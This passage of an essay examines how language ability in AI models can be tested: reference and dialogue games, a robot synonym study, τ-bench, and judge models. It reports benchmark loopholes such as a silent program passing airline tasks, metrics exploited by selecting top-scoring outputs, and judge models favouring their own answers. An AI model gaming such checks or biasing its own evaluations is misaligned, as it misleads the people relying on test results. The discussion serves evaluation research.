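The study by Jones and Bergen shows how much can depend on the choice of judges. Without a persona, LLaMa won 47 per cent of its rounds against people from Prolific, which was not significantly worse than chance, but 26 per cent against students, which was significantly worse. Whether it passed would therefore have depended on which group judged it. According to UC San Diego, students may have done better because they shared more common ground, such as details of campus life. Nothing that the researchers asked about individuals, including age, knowledge of language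 models and frequency of using chatbots, predicted accuracy in both groups, so a tester could not have used those questions to pick out good judges.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, suggests that interrogators disagree only because some come closer than others to an ideal interrogator. This ideal interrogator would find the shortest possible description of any reply given the system's other replies, and so would know exactly how predictable it was from the others. No person or program can do this in general, but Choi holds that the ideal still gives interrogators' disagreements a right answer. That may be true when they disagree about whether a reply is new. When they disagree about whether a reply is correct, Choi's argument applies only in domains where someone can specify correctness, which nobody has done for letters of condolence.

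David Hume gave a more practical answer in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), using a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. After that, we have reason to trust the two men about other barrels, even those that nobody empties.

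Planted errors can serve as keys of this kind. A tester can give more weight in doubtful cases to the people who notice a swapped name or a planted insult. She then selects judges without relying on the verdicts she wants them to settle. This works better for careful reading than for tact, since someone who proofreads well may still be bad at comforting people.

### Communities with different norms

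To table a motion means to put it up for discussion in Britain and to postpone it in the United States. If correct usage is what suitable speakers accept, then "We tabled the motion, so we never discussed it" is correct in Boston and a contradiction in London. Pooling survey answers from both cities would show that English speakers disagree, but it would hide the clear rule that each city follows.

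The natural reply is to name the community and count a usage as correct there if suitable members accept it. This makes the standard relative, as the time of day is relative to a time zone, but that causes no trouble as long as the tester says which community she means. Segersven and Henttonen treat the Turing test itself this way, as a test of whether someone can pass as a member of a particular social world. A model that passes in one may fail in another. They mention an earlier study in which a model was fluent in rock climbers' slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

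It is harder to decide which community's norms count when the writer and reader belong to different ones. A young ward clerk may write to an elderly widow from another country, whose relatives would find his friendliness disrespectful. Her community's norms should probably come first, because the letter is written for her. But she knows that the clerk is young and foreign, and may forgive friendliness that she would resent from a nephew.

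The tester might keep narrowing the community, first to elderly widows from that country, then to those who had been nurses, until it contains only this widow. But Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that if whatever seems right to one person is right, the word "right" has lost its use, because she could never be mistaken. A community has to be large enough for its members to correct one another. There is still an answer to what suits this particular widow, but it depends on her, and a community's shared norms can only help us guess it.

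### A majority that is wrong

The researchers knew who had written each answer, so they could tell that most of the Finnish judges who relied on colloquial language were wrong. Agreement among the judges could not have made them right. A defender of the proposal can accept this, because authorship is a fact about the past that convention doesn't settle, and still hold that convention settles what words mean.

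In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis defined a convention, roughly, as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, when another regularity would have served as well. If nearly everyone in a country drives on the left by convention, the convention there can't really be to drive on the right. Similarly, English speakers could have used "died" to mean "recovered", but if they all use it for dying as a settled practice, they can't be wrong about what it means in English. This is the best case for thinking that a community's agreement sets the standard for meaning and is not merely good evidence of it.

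Appealing to convention makes the community's practice the authority, which is different from its members' opinions about that practice. The linguist William Labov found in the 1960s that many New Yorkers claimed to pronounce an "r" that they usually dropped. People may likewise tell a researcher that they never use a phrase that they do use. So a majority in a survey can be wrong about its own conventions, and a tester should prefer evidence of what people say and accept in ordinary life.

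Speakers also defer to others on some questions. Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm", because other people could tell the difference and he was willing to accept their correction. If most of a village calls a certain beech an elm, the villagers are wrong by a standard they themselves accept. The proposal can allow for this by asking what speakers would accept after hearing from the people they defer to, instead of counting their first answers.

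Appropriateness is the hardest case, because a whole community can accept a way of speaking that is plainly bad. Doctors once commonly discussed patients at the bedside as though the patients were not there, and their colleagues, if surveyed, would have said nothing was wrong with it. If speaking appropriately means following the norms of the time, those doctors spoke appropriately. We can accept that conclusion and add that the norm was bad. Agreement can then still define appropriateness, but passing the test does not guarantee that someone has spoken well.

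A better reply is that communities also have ways of criticising their norms. Schlangen distinguishes a response that is merely a symptom of understanding from one that is a commitment, which others can challenge and the speaker must then justify. A patient could have asked the doctors why they said "he" when he was lying in front of them. They would have struggled to justify it in terms they accepted elsewhere, since they would not have spoken about a colleague that way. On this view, the standard is what suitable speakers would still accept after hearing the objections. This is more plausible than a headcount but much harder to apply, because nobody can collect all the objections, and whoever decides which were good is again using her own judgement of what is appropriate.

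## Can practical results replace the judgement?

People who disagree about whether a request was well worded can often settle it by looking at the result. If a nurse asks a porter for a wheelchair and he brings one, her request succeeded. One proposal is to test language this way wherever possible, by observing results that nobody has to interpret. The tester would then not need an answer key or a panel of suitable speakers.

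### Describing an object so that someone can pick it

The simplest test of this kind is a reference game, in which one player describes an object and another picks it out. Psychologists have used such games since at least 1964. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) describes a version for language models, in which a round goes roughly like this:

1. Both players see the same three grids, possibly in different orders.
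2. A program tells the describer which grid is the target.
3. The describer writes a description, such as "the one with a filled diagonal".
4. The guesser reads the description and picks a grid.
5. The program compares the pick with the target.

Because the grids' order may differ, the describer can't rely on "the second one" and has to describe the pattern. Whether a description succeeds depends heavily on context, since "the one with a filled diagonal" is useless if all three grids have one. But the program applies the success condition without interpreting the description.

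The tester doesn't need to trust either player, even if the guesser seems to have taken over the job of judging the description. A guesser picking at random would have about a one in 3.5 billion chance of making 20 correct picks in a row. If the players manage this with newly chosen targets and no other way to communicate, the messages must have carried information about the grids. The tester can know this without understanding the messages, so at least one kind of practical result doesn't depend on her own command of the language.

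She can also correct a less than perfect score for guessing. If the guesser understands a proportion u of the descriptions and picks at random for the rest, the expected proportion of correct picks is

p = u + (1 − u)/3, so u = (3p − 1)/2

A guesser who is right 80 per cent of the time has probably understood about 70 per cent of the descriptions.

The tester still doesn't know whether the players were using English. If both use "left" to mean "right", they will pick the correct grid every time. If only one of them does, they will keep failing, and the tester can't tell from the score which one is at fault. Two copies of one model could well share such oddities, as the machine-only synonym "lack" suggests. The tester can fix this by pairing the candidate with someone whose English the tester already trusts. This assumes the partner is competent, but a person who doubts only the candidate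 has no reason to object.

### Dialogue games

Schlangen proposes building tests of language understanding around a broader class of activities that he calls dialogue games. A dialogue game has a clear beginning and end, and its players try to reach a predetermined goal state mainly by producing and understanding language. Reference games are one type, and in others the players build something, find their way around, negotiate or teach each other.

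His argument starts with an imagined household robot that helps someone put together furniture. When sent to fetch a box cutter from a drawer, it calls back to ask which drawer. Later it sees the person looking doubtfully at a screw and says, "no, the other one". Written questions about written passages don't test either ability. A recording of the conversation wouldn't be enough either, because each remark depends on the one before, and the recording can't show what would have happened if the robot had asked something else. A game can also limit how much the players need to know about the world, which helps with the earlier problem of the model that answers a question about root beer from memory.

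Schlangen also warns that a game can be too simple. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd built around 1970, followed typed instructions about toy blocks in a simulated world and seemed to understand them well. The philosopher John Haugeland objected that it seemed to understand only because nothing in its world could require real understanding. Schlangen proposes making games gradually harder, for instance by replacing typed messages with speech or a still scene with a changing one. This is sensible, but it could take many steps to get from moving blocks to a task like writing a letter of condolence.

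Players can also reach the goal without using the ability the designer had in mind. In a game called MeetUp, two people who could not see each other moved through separate copies of the same virtual building and had to end up in the same room. Schlangen and his collaborators designed the game to make players plan together, but often one player simply stood still and answered the other's questions. These players succeeded, but their success was not evidence of joint planning.

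*A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) describes clembench, a collection of such games for language models. In its version of Taboo, one player has to get another to guess a word without using certain related words. In one game, a copy of Llama-3.1-405B had to describe "ugly" without saying "displeasing", "despicable" or "unattractive". Its clue was "Something that is not pleasing to the eye, often making a bad impression." A second copy guessed "eyesore", and the program running the game prompted the first for another clue.

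Schlangen and colleagues call this kind of test reference-free because nobody has to write a model answer. Nobody writes model clues, but the target word still serves as a one-word answer key. A guess of "hideous" would be marked wrong, even though it would show that the clue had conveyed nearly the right idea. Requiring the exact word does less harm here than in an ordinary quiz, because the describer can respond with a better clue. Someone also has to choose the forbidden words, which clembench's designers did partly with WordNet, a database in which people had already recorded how words are related.

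The largest recent set of results comes from Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*. They ran nine models through 14 games in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. Each model played against itself, 400 times in most languages. Its score was

score = (percentage of games completed without breaking the rules) × (average quality of those games) / 100

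so a model that completed 90 per cent of its games with an average quality of 80 would score 72. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | English | Maltese | Irish | Average of 30 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 84.9 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 78.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 40.5 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 54.6 | 12.3 | 19.3 | 40.5 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 21.4 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 16.0 |

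The method can clearly separate models, and it extends to new languages with little extra work because the program that scores a game doesn't change. Hakimov and colleagues had one language model translate the instructions and another correct the translations. Native speakers checked the results for six languages, but not for Maltese.

GPT-5.4's score in Maltese therefore shows only that two copies of the model can complete tasks using whatever they write when the instructions are in Maltese. The score would be the same whether a Maltese speaker found their messages excellent or very strange. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model can lose a game by leaving out a required label such as "CLUE:", an omission a human partner would hardly notice.

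Even competent speakers don't always get full marks. In an earlier study that Schlangen and colleagues summarise, people scored 100 for quality at the reference game but 80.5 at Taboo and 72 at Wordle, where players guess a hidden word from feedback about its letters. The lower scores don't mean that people knew less English when they played those games.

### A robot and two bowls

Practical results can also test synonyms. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (Kurihara and Sunamoto, 2026) studied GR00T N1.7, an Nvidia model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In a simulated kitchen, one black bowl stood on a stove and another on a wooden cabinet. The instruction specified which bowl to pick up and put on a plate.

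The researchers replaced "stove" with words such as "hob" and "cooktop", and "wooden cabinet" with words such as "sideboard" and "cupboard". None of these replacements had appeared in the training instructions. The researchers also substituted made-up words. They counted a bowl as chosen if the robot's gripper came within 10 centimetres of it, which a program can measure.

| Word for the landmark | Stove task: right bowl | Stove task: finished | Cabinet task: right bowl | Cabinet task: finished |
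|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Five synonyms | 237 of 250 | 225 of 250 | 223 of 250 | 169 of 250 |
| Three made-up words | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 4 of 150 | 2 of 150 |

The robot was responding to the words, because it almost never went to the right bowl when given made-up ones. Swapping the landmarks confirmed this. When the researchers put "sideboard" into the stove task, the robot went to the bowl on the cabinet in 41 of 50 attempts, and when they put "hob" into the cabinet task, it went to the bowl on the stove every time.

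The robot sometimes chose the right bowl but didn't finish the task. It failed to finish the cabinet task in 81 of the attempts with synonyms. In 54 of these it had approached the right bowl, and in the other 27 it had approached neither bowl. A tester who counted only finished tasks would have concluded that the robot understood the synonyms for "cabinet" about two thirds of the time, although it had chosen the right bowl about nine times in ten.

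In another task, where the right bowl stood next to a ramekin (a small dish), the count of finished attempts would have been an absurd test of meaning. With five synonyms for "ramekin", the robot finished 32 of 250 attempts, but with made-up words it finished 107 of 151. By that measure, the made-up words would be closer in meaning to "ramekin" than its synonyms are. Kurihara and Sunamoto sensibly based their claims about meaning on the other two tasks, where the word determines which of two bowls is right.

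Like Duneau's test, this one requires someone to identify the synonyms beforehand. Kurihara and Sunamoto chose words that they judged to name the same landmark in that scene. In a room with only a stove and a cabinet, "sideboard" and "dresser" both refer to the cabinet, so the robot's choices can't reveal that the words differ in meaning. Adding a dresser to the kitchen would help, but the tester would think of adding it only if she already knew that the words differ.

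### Checking a database

Much of what people do with words at work leaves a record, such as a changed booking. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used such records in *τ-bench*, a test of customer service in shops and airlines. One language model plays a customer, who might want to change a flight. The model under test talks to the customer, follows the company's written policy and edits a database. A program then compares the final database with the state the designers chose in advance. If the customer needed information, such as a price, the program also checks whether the model's messages included it.

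The designers tried to write each task so that the policy allowed only one final state. Specifying that state is much easier than listing every good reply, because thousands of different conversations can end with the same booking. It is also reasonable to care more about the booking than the wording.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found a serious fault in this test while drawing up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. A program that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, more than a system based on GPT-4o. Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a ticket that doesn't qualify. In those cases the database should stay unchanged, so a program that never replies can pass.

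A tester can fix part of this by reporting how a silent program would score, much as one corrects a multiple-choice test for guessing. But a clerk who kindly explains why a refund is impossible and a clerk who says nothing leave the same record, so someone has to check what each one said to tell them apart. Searching for required words isn't enough, since a reply that recited the customer's entire file would probably contain them.

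### What does success in communication consist in?

A robot that goes to the right bowl and then drops it seems to have understood the instruction. If so, success in communication is different from success in the task. In *What is Communicative Success?*, Pagin (2008) points out that we are usually confident we have understood a newspaper or a conversation, but this confidence, even when justified, doesn't give us a clear idea of what communicative success is.

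The traditional answer is that communication succeeds when the hearer ends up with the thought the speaker expressed. This explains why the robot's clumsiness doesn't matter. But it brings back the problem of synonymy, because a checker would have to decide whether two thoughts have the same content. That is harder than comparing two sentences, because thoughts, unlike sentences, can't be observed directly.

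Communication also doesn't seem to require identical thoughts. Simpson (2024), in *Communication in the Face of Mismatch*, mentions an experiment in which Dutch speakers coloured in the arm of a drawn figure. Half included the hand and half stopped at the wrist. If someone from the first group says that he had his arm in a cast for two weeks, someone from the second may picture his hand free, but they will usually communicate without trouble. Valente and Onofri (2021), in *A Puzzle about Communication*, similarly argue that understanding can't consist in the transfer of a thought from speaker to hearer. They draw on Kripke's story about Peter, who doesn't realise that Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman are the same man.

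A weaker requirement is that both people have the same thing in mind. The philosopher Alexander Sandgren defends a view of this kind. In Simpson's example, John and Mary are watching a puppy. John thinks it looks like Frege and Mary thinks it looks like Russell, but their beliefs are about the same dog. A reference game measures something close to this, because a correct pick shows that the guesser has settled on the describer's grid, whatever else the two think about it.

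Simpson seems right to object that a theory of communication can't leave out content altogether. Suppose a clerk writes to a widow, "Your husband passed away", and she, being new to English, takes it to mean that he has moved to another ward. She and the clerk have the same man in mind, but she hasn't understood the letter. Simpson and Pagin (in later work) both suggest that the contents need only be similar. Similarity is a more realistic standard than identity, but the checker must still decide which differences matter. For example, the difference about the hand would matter to an employer who wanted to know whether the man could type.

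*What Did You Mean by That?* (Rapaport, 2002) makes this less troubling. Rapaport accepts that no two people mean exactly the same thing by their words, but holds that they can ignore small misunderstandings and reduce the others by negotiation. The employer can ask about the hand. On this view, a tester should check whether people notice and repair misunderstandings, which they can do in a game with several turns. She could also count how many questions they need, though someone has to recognise which remarks are requests for clarification.

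Other theories define success by what people do. *Two pictures of communication* sets David Lewis's account of communication as a kind of coordination against the view that speaker and hearer share a content. In Lewis's example, Paul Revere and a church sexton agreed that one lantern would mean the British were coming by land and two would mean they were coming by sea. The arrangement works if Revere gives the right warning, and an observer could check this against the route the soldiers took.

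Hernández Conde, in *An expectation based view of human communication*, goes further and judges whether an exchange succeeded by how it ends. The speaker relies on how she expected the hearer to behave and how he publicly responds, so she doesn't need to read his mind. Kabbach (2024), in *Language against Communication*, gives a reason to want such an account, arguing that theories of language presuppose mutual understanding instead of finding it by careful observation. But an exchange may end as the speaker expected, and so count as successful, even though the hearer misunderstood her.

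### Luck and help

Brian Loar described a case of this sort in 1976. Smith and Jones are watching a man on television. They don't realise that he is also the man they see on the train every morning, whom they have just been talking about. Smith says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, but Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train. If Smith then asked Jones to pick out the stockbroker from some photographs, Jones would pick the right one, even though he had misunderstood what Smith said.

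Gricean theories rule out some lucky successes by requiring the hearer to recognise what the speaker intended. Hyska (2023) explains in *Luck and the Value of Communication* that some of these theories add a further condition against luck. Valente, in *On Successful Communication, Intentions and False Beliefs*, discusses a criterion that also requires the hearer's thought to be true in the same circumstances as the speaker's. These conditions may well describe communication better than any count of correct picks. But a checker can't apply them without finding out what the speaker intended, which usually means interpreting what she said.

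Luck is less of a problem for a tester than for a definition. Jones is right only because the two men happen to be the same person. If the tester repeats the question with different people on television, the coincidence will soon disappear and Jones will start to make mistakes. The tester can vary the examples without a definition of luck, but she needs some idea of which coincidences to rule out.

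A partner's help is harder to allow for. Suppose a clerk writes "Husband things ward 4 you come bag Friday" to a widow, who works out what he wants and arrives on Friday with a bag. He gets the result he hoped for even though his language is poor. A tester could replace her with a partner who acts only on the literal meaning of the words, but that partner would also misunderstand plenty of good English. A competent hearer, for example, may take "It's cold in here" as a request to close the window. The tester therefore has to decide how much help is normal, which depends on how people ordinarily talk.

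Good speech can also fail for unrelated reasons. The post may lose a perfect letter, and a patient may ignore clear advice. These accidents tend to average out if every candidate faces the same ones, but one clerk may have to write to more distressed families than another, so the tester has to assign cases at random.

### Effective speech and appropriate speech

Austin distinguished what we do in saying something, such as warning or promising, from the effects we bring about by saying it, such as frightening or consoling someone. His felicity conditions apply mainly to the acts, while practical results measure the effects, so a speaker can meet one standard and fail the other.

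Fundraising shows how well effectiveness can work as a success condition. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donations can be counted without understanding the sales pitch, and donors had good reason not to give their own money just to be polite. The result is strong evidence that the AI was better at getting people to give.

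Raising more money for a charity isn't evidence that an AI spoke more appropriately. One canvasser might describe the charity's work accurately and leave when an old man says he can't afford to give. Another might tell the man that a child will die if he refuses, and get fifty pounds. The second canvasser is more effective but behaves much worse. A tester couldn't tell from the amount raised which kind of canvasser she was dealing with, whether it was a person or a program.

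She could set limits and count only the donations a canvasser raised within them. Some limits are easy to check. The charity's accounts will show whether a claim about its spending was true, and a recording will show whether the canvasser stayed after a plain "no". It is harder to check whether an emotional appeal put unfair pressure on someone. That depends on who the person was and how the canvasser spoke, so the checker needs a sense of what is appropriate.

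Even the effect of a condolence letter is hard to observe. A widow who cries over it may be hurt or comforted, and she may send a thank-you note only out of politeness. The tester can ask her whether the letter helped. This leaves the judgement to the person best placed to make it, and her answer would be good enough for many purposes.

But the letter that consoled the widow most might be the one that said her husband died peacefully with her name on his lips, when he died in pain and alone. The tester can check that letter against the ward's notes and mark it down. Another letter could be true but presume too much, for instance by telling her that she will soon be happy again. If she found it comforting, a tester who thinks it was the wrong thing to write will have to explain what was wrong with it apart from its effect.

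## Can one language model check another?

If a letter can comfort the widow and still be the wrong one to write, someone has to read the letter and judge it. Reading is slow, so testers increasingly use a judge model, a language model that marks other models' responses. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated that 19,500 comparisons between long answers would take people about 100 days and cost about $82,000. A cheap model could make them in under an hour for less than $7.

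Circularity is a greater worry when the examiner is a language model than when it is a person. A judge model uses the ability being tested, and it may also have learned that ability from much the same text as the model it is judging. If so, it probably has some of the same gaps.

### From a prompt to a score

A judge consists of a model and a fixed set of instructions. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, describe the usual arrangement, which works roughly like this:

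1. The tester writes a template that states the criteria and the form of the verdict, with gaps for a request and a response.
2. A program fills the gaps and sends the text to the model.
3. The model writes an explanation and a verdict.
4. The program extracts the verdict.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a template for rating one quality of a summary, such as completeness, with a whole number from 1 to 5. Other templates are for choosing the better of two responses or ranking several.

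A program can't always extract the model's verdict. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop 7 of their 37 models because those models too often garbled the short structured answer the program needed. Even a well-formed score is only text the model produced in reply to a prompt, so the tester can't tell from the score itself whether it is a good one.

In one of the eight tasks, models judged whether the two short statements in each of 50 pairs meant the same thing. GPT-4o and several larger open models did well on all eight tasks. But one person had decided which answers were correct, so the result shows only that these models agreed with that person.

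### Entailment in both directions

Some testers judge sameness of meaning with a narrower tool. A natural language inference (NLI) program reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) gives a typical rule. Two answers s₁ and s₂ to a question x have the same meaning if and only if

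P(s₁ entails s₂, given x) > τ and P(s₂ entails s₁, given x) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the designer chooses. "The patient died on Tuesday" and "The patient passed away on Tuesday" should pass in both directions. "The patient died" should fail, because it follows from the sentence about Tuesday but not the other way round.

Farquhar and colleagues made this rule well known in 2024 with semantic entropy, a measure meant to detect when a language model is making up an answer. As *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes it, a program sorts several answers to one question into groups. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if nothing matches. In the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and the entropy is

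H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If a model generates ten differently worded answers that all mean the patient died on Tuesday, the entropy is 0. If five answers mean Tuesday and five mean Wednesday, it is 1, and if the answers are split evenly among five days, it is about 2.3. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing, but low entropy is less informative because a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time.

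The rule would not have satisfied Quine, because two sentences entail each other when neither could be true without the other, and "could" is one of the notions he distrusted. NLI programs don't need a definition of "could" because they learn from pairs that people have labelled, so they extend people's judgements to new sentences without replacing them. The rule also ignores tone, as did the substitution test that Quine examined, so it would treat "kicked the bucket" and "died" as having the same meaning.

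Later tests gave mixed results. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the groupings matched people's for 80 to 89 per cent of answer pairs. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs that a small NLI program had merged and found that 8 per cent of the merges were clearly wrong. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy was a weak detector of made-up answers on its own, with a score of 0.595. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means that every made-up answer has a higher entropy than every sound one.

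*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a more systematic problem. For each of 1,000 questions, the researchers paired the shortest correct answer with the longest. For the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, one answer was just "Charles Darwin" and the other added that he published it in 1859. The NLI program's probability of entailment, averaged over both directions, was only 0.291. The longer answer ought to entail the shorter one, and if the program had reliably recognised this, the average would have been about 0.5 or more. Perhaps it did badly because a bare name isn't a statement.

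In the other direction, the program was right to find no entailment, since "Charles Darwin" leaves out the date. The two answers are equally correct, but they aren't synonymous, so a tester has to decide which relation she wants before she can say whether the program has made a mistake. Human annotators also agree much less about pairs like this one, in which the second text may or may not be true, than about clear entailments and contradictions, according to *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026).

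### The charge of circularity

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) state this objection mathematically in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*. A measure that uses a reference computes M(x, y, y*), where x is the source text, y the translation and y* the reference. Without a reference, it computes only M(x, y). A translation system also scores possible translations of x and chooses one that scores well. The measure therefore defines a translation system, which outputs whichever y makes M(x, y) largest, and no other system can score higher on that measure. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that such a measure rewards systems for resembling the one it defines.

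One measure, Prism-src, scores a translation by the probability that a particular translation model assigns to it. One test used a German sentence about a man who isn't ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater". *Kater* means both "tomcat" and "hangover". A search for the translation with the highest score produced "he has only one powerful cat", which scored −0.4, while a human translation with "hangover" scored −1.6.

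A second measure, COMET-QE, was trained on human ratings and was less biased against human translations. But the researchers could still exploit it by generating several candidates with a translation system and keeping the one that COMET-QE scored highest. For German to English, this raised the best score from 0.347 to 0.478. Outputs chosen in such ways were often average or worse on measures that use reference translations, although the researchers could not afford to have people rate them.

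The equivalence between measures and systems isn't a fault in itself. Any checker that looks only at the request and the response defines a best response. Even a perfect checker does this, and its top-rated response would be perfect. The problem is a measure's errors, because a system can score well by making the same ones.

Deutsch and colleagues recommended using reference-free measures only to diagnose how models behave. That advice now looks too strict for comparing ordinary systems. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) noted that such measures had improved. In the 2026 translation results, scores from a judge model without references matched human judgments better than scores from the measures that used references.

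Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue more broadly that when software has one language model consult another, the second model's opinion adds no warrant for a proposition. On their account, warrant consists of the observations behind the proposition and the rules that lead from them to it. A step adds warrant only if it introduces a new observation or a new, validated rule, and a model's opinion is neither. In their example, a program asks an "expert" model how risky a task is, receives the answer "High risk", and files it as an observation, as if it had come from a database.

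They derive the conclusion that circular justification is inevitable from three assumptions about the software:

- It treats the outputs of the model and of its tools as the same type of proposition.
- It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation.
- It lets propositions from language models influence which propositions it may assert.

They add that the problem lies in the types, so that neither a better model nor calibration of the judge can remove it.

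The proof relies on the judge's verdict and the candidate's answer being the same type of thing. But two propositions of the same type can come from different sources, and it matters what information the judge has. An expert model that diagnoses pneumonia without new information about the patient adds no observation, whereas a judge model that marks a letter receives the letter itself, which is what the tester wants to know about.

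### What human ratings can add

The claim about calibration is harder to defend, even on Romanchuk and Bondar's own definitions. Suppose people read 200 letters and consider 50 bad. The judge flags 40 of the bad letters and 15 of the 150 good ones. It therefore passes 90 per cent of good letters and 20 per cent of bad ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. These counts are new observations that help determine how far to trust the judge's verdict on the next letter.

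Romanchuk and Bondar might answer that the people supplied the warrant and the judge only passes it on. That is also true of thermometers, and both writers class sensors among the tools whose results can count as observations. A sensor also turns one thing into another by a process that can go wrong, and we trust it because someone has compared its readings with something else. Whether a tool contains a language model seems less important than whether anyone has made that comparison.

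They are right about judges that nobody has validated, which are common. Validation also doesn't remove the original circularity, because the people who rated the 200 letters used their own sense of what is appropriate. Validation gives people a reason to trust the judge if they already trust those raters.

Good overall agreement with human ratings can also hide a judge's peculiarities. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that three had a bias about response length and one did not. A tester who checked only how often each judge agreed with people might miss this difference, which would matter if one candidate wrote much longer letters than the rest.

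### Judges that favour their own answers

If judges share errors with the models they mark, they should be especially lenient towards their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this with 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, in random order and without the names of the models that had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

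bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model can't get a high bias merely by writing well.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect persisted when the judges received no marking criteria. It was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when they ranked simulated consultations with patients. Telling the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so they were probably responding to content or style rather than to the names.

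No clinician ranked the answers, so bias is measured against the other judges' rankings. A model with correct information about a drug that the others lacked would write a better answer and rightly rank it higher, but this would count as bias. This is unlikely to explain all of the measured bias, because even the models whose answers ranked among the weakest favoured their own.

Simpler comparisons can mislead badly. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges scored their own responses and other models'. On average, Kimi K2.6 scored its own responses 1.09 points higher, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. These raw gaps mix bias with real differences between the responses, and the apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for those differences.

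*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of self-preference, under which a judge shows it only to the extent that it favours its own inferior response more than a similarly inferior one from another model. The reason is that a model tends to write bad answers to questions it finds hard, and it will probably also mark answers to those questions badly. A model that has only learned that *Kater* means "tomcat" may write "cat" and then approve "cat" from anyone.

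The distinction helps explain why judges err, but a judge that approves the candidate's mistakes is a problem for the tester whether or not it would also approve another model's. Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to avoid this. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave similarly to themselves, as Deutsch and colleagues had predicted.

Some errors seem to be common to judge models in general. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared ratings of responses' verbosity with their length. The correlation was 0.87 for judge models but 0.44 for people, presumably because people distinguish length from wordiness. The judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also tended to match the model's description of itself, while people's ratings did not. Averaging several judges removes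 only the errors that differ between them, so errors like these would remain.

### Consistent judges can be wrong

Testers sometimes check a judge model by asking it the same question again. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judge models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score each of 300 responses three times on a 100-point scale. Nine people also scored every response.

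LLaMA gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of the responses, and Qwen for 92.3 per cent. But the correlation with the people's average score was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average. Both judges did best on factual questions and poorly on writing, where their correlations with people were 0.156 and 0.132. These results show that a model can repeat its scores almost perfectly and still judge poorly. Both judges are small, old models, and the responses came from an even older one, so the results are weak evidence about the best judges of 2026.

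Inconsistency is more informative. Feng and colleagues had language-model judges compare every pair of answers twice, once in each order, for 650 questions with six answers each. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first will give contradictory verdicts, as will one that picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If the answers have a true ranking, with ties allowed, a judge got at least as many verdicts wrong as the minimum number that would have to change to make its verdicts consistent.

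When six models of very different ability wrote the answers, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave contradictory verdicts on 7 per cent of pairs. When a single capable model wrote all six, Gemini's rate rose to 25 per cent, and GPT-5-Chat's was 44 per cent. Even without human ratings, these contradictions show that on average at least four of Gemini's 30 verdicts on each of these harder questions were wrong.

People were inconsistent on 33 per cent of the harder pairs. But different people judged the two orders, so this figure includes ordinary disagreement between them and doesn't mean a person contradicts herself more often than Gemini does.

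Judge models most need checking in languages with little training text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judge models in several languages or in languages with little training text. Eight never compared the judge with human ratings or known answers, and three of those eight used it to mark text in languages such as Nepali and Yorùbá. Another paper presented a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English.

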